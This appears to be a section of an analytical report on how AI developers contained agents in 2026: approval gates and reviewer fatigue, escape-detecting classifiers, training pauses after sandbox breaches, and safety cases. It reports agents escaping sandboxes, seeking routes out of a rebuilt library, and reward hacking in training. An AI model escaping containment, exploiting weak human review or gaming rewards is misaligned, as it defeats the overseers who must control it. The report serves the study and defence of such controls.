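An approval gate takes staff time, and reviewers may grow less careful, as Anthropic staff have when approving their coding agent's commands. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer will see a harmful one only about once every 200 days.

Human review also failed at times in Anthropic's training. The company's monitors flagged environments that rewarded cheating or had other faults, and a person decided what to do about each. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. By spring 2026, Anthropic was also producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should catch more faults but will give reviewers more work.

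The maintainer in the UK case, who was deciding whether to accept unfamiliar code into a project, did better. Open-source maintainers expect to examine such code, and this one probably had no deadline that depended on accepting it. An employee who approves an agent's requests all day has much less reason to be suspicious and often wants the work finished. An approval gate is more likely to work if the person approving requests can refuse without delaying their own work.

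Automatic gates scale better, but they also interrupt legitimate work. When OpenAI returned a long-running model to limited internal use, it started with conservative controls and later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Starting strict and loosening later is safer than the reverse, for the same reason an allowlist is safer than a blocklist.

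If Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends a test run, which staff can usually repeat.

### Training pauses and slower research

Both companies also stopped work while they repaired their limits.

| Company | What stopped | Length | Status at last report |
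|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its production training environments | About a month from April | Finished |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations | Internal ones briefly, external ones for longer, from 23 July | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Most training running by 31 August, some environments still paused |
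| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Restarted, with the largest runs still on hold that day |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days in September | Restarted 1 October |

In August, OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and that it had "incurred great cost", but it gave no figure, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI was moving workloads to more secure environments one group at a time, so many remained paused after the two-week training pause ended. It prioritized safety and alignment work, which reduced the loss of research that might make agents safer, one of the worst side effects of a pause.

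Anthropic had already lost training time and delayed product work before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after finding signs of reward hacking. In spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The month-long freeze was probably worthwhile, since Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems and reinstated them only after repairs.

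The delays look modest next to the companies' overall pace. OpenAI's August and September pauses totalled 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and they did not stop all its work, since smaller training runs continued in August. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, despite the summer's pauses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

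That estimate can't isolate the effect of the pauses, and Anthropic might have progressed faster without them. The assessment is also hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, the benchmark trend casts doubt on the idea that a few weeks of repairs must severely set back a leading developer.

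Companies may worry more about falling behind a rival than about the lost weeks. A developer that is a month ahead loses its whole lead if it alone pauses for a month, but keeps it if its rival pauses too. Anthropic therefore distinguishes its own decisions to slow down from industry-wide coordination, which it wants to be lawful and verifiable. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed.

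OpenAI's 11-day pause is a better example of how to restart than its response in July, when it repaired one server and restarted its tests the next day. Before resuming training on 1 October, the company used its own agents to test the new boundaries, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI ran these boundary tests itself, so they can't establish that the new limits will hold, but the company at least looked for routes other than the one an agent had just used.

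### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries and considers how to apply it to frontier AI. OpenAI's proposal would apply safety cases earlier, during training, when an agent may already have tools and be able to reach outside systems.

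A safety-case rule would require the people who want to continue a run to explain what the agents can reach, which limits stop them from going further, and what evidence there is that those limits work. When OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, nobody had to show that it was safe. At the July restart, the rule would have required staff to argue that the agents wouldn't look for another way out of the rebuilt library, and it is hard to see what evidence they could have offered.

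The requirement would be less useful if developers treated it as paperwork. Before the breaches, Anthropic could have written a convincing safety case for its cyber tests by arguing that they had no internet access, which everyone involved believed. The case would have helped only if somebody had demanded proof and tested the connection.

Outside reviewers could demand such proof, but they would need to see confidential evidence. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests a workable compromise. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say when a redaction had significantly affected its findings. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they can tell how much the conclusion depends on it. A regulator with full access would be in a stronger position, but it would need staff who could judge the evidence quickly enough to avoid delaying training for months.

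A safety case also needs an expiry date. AISI's decision to allow open internet access had seemed reasonable for earlier models, but AISI mistakenly kept relying on it as the models became more capable. Training changes a model, so a case that was sound in the first week of a run may not be sound in the tenth. Developers would have to update the case at set points during the run, and pause the run if they could no longer support it.
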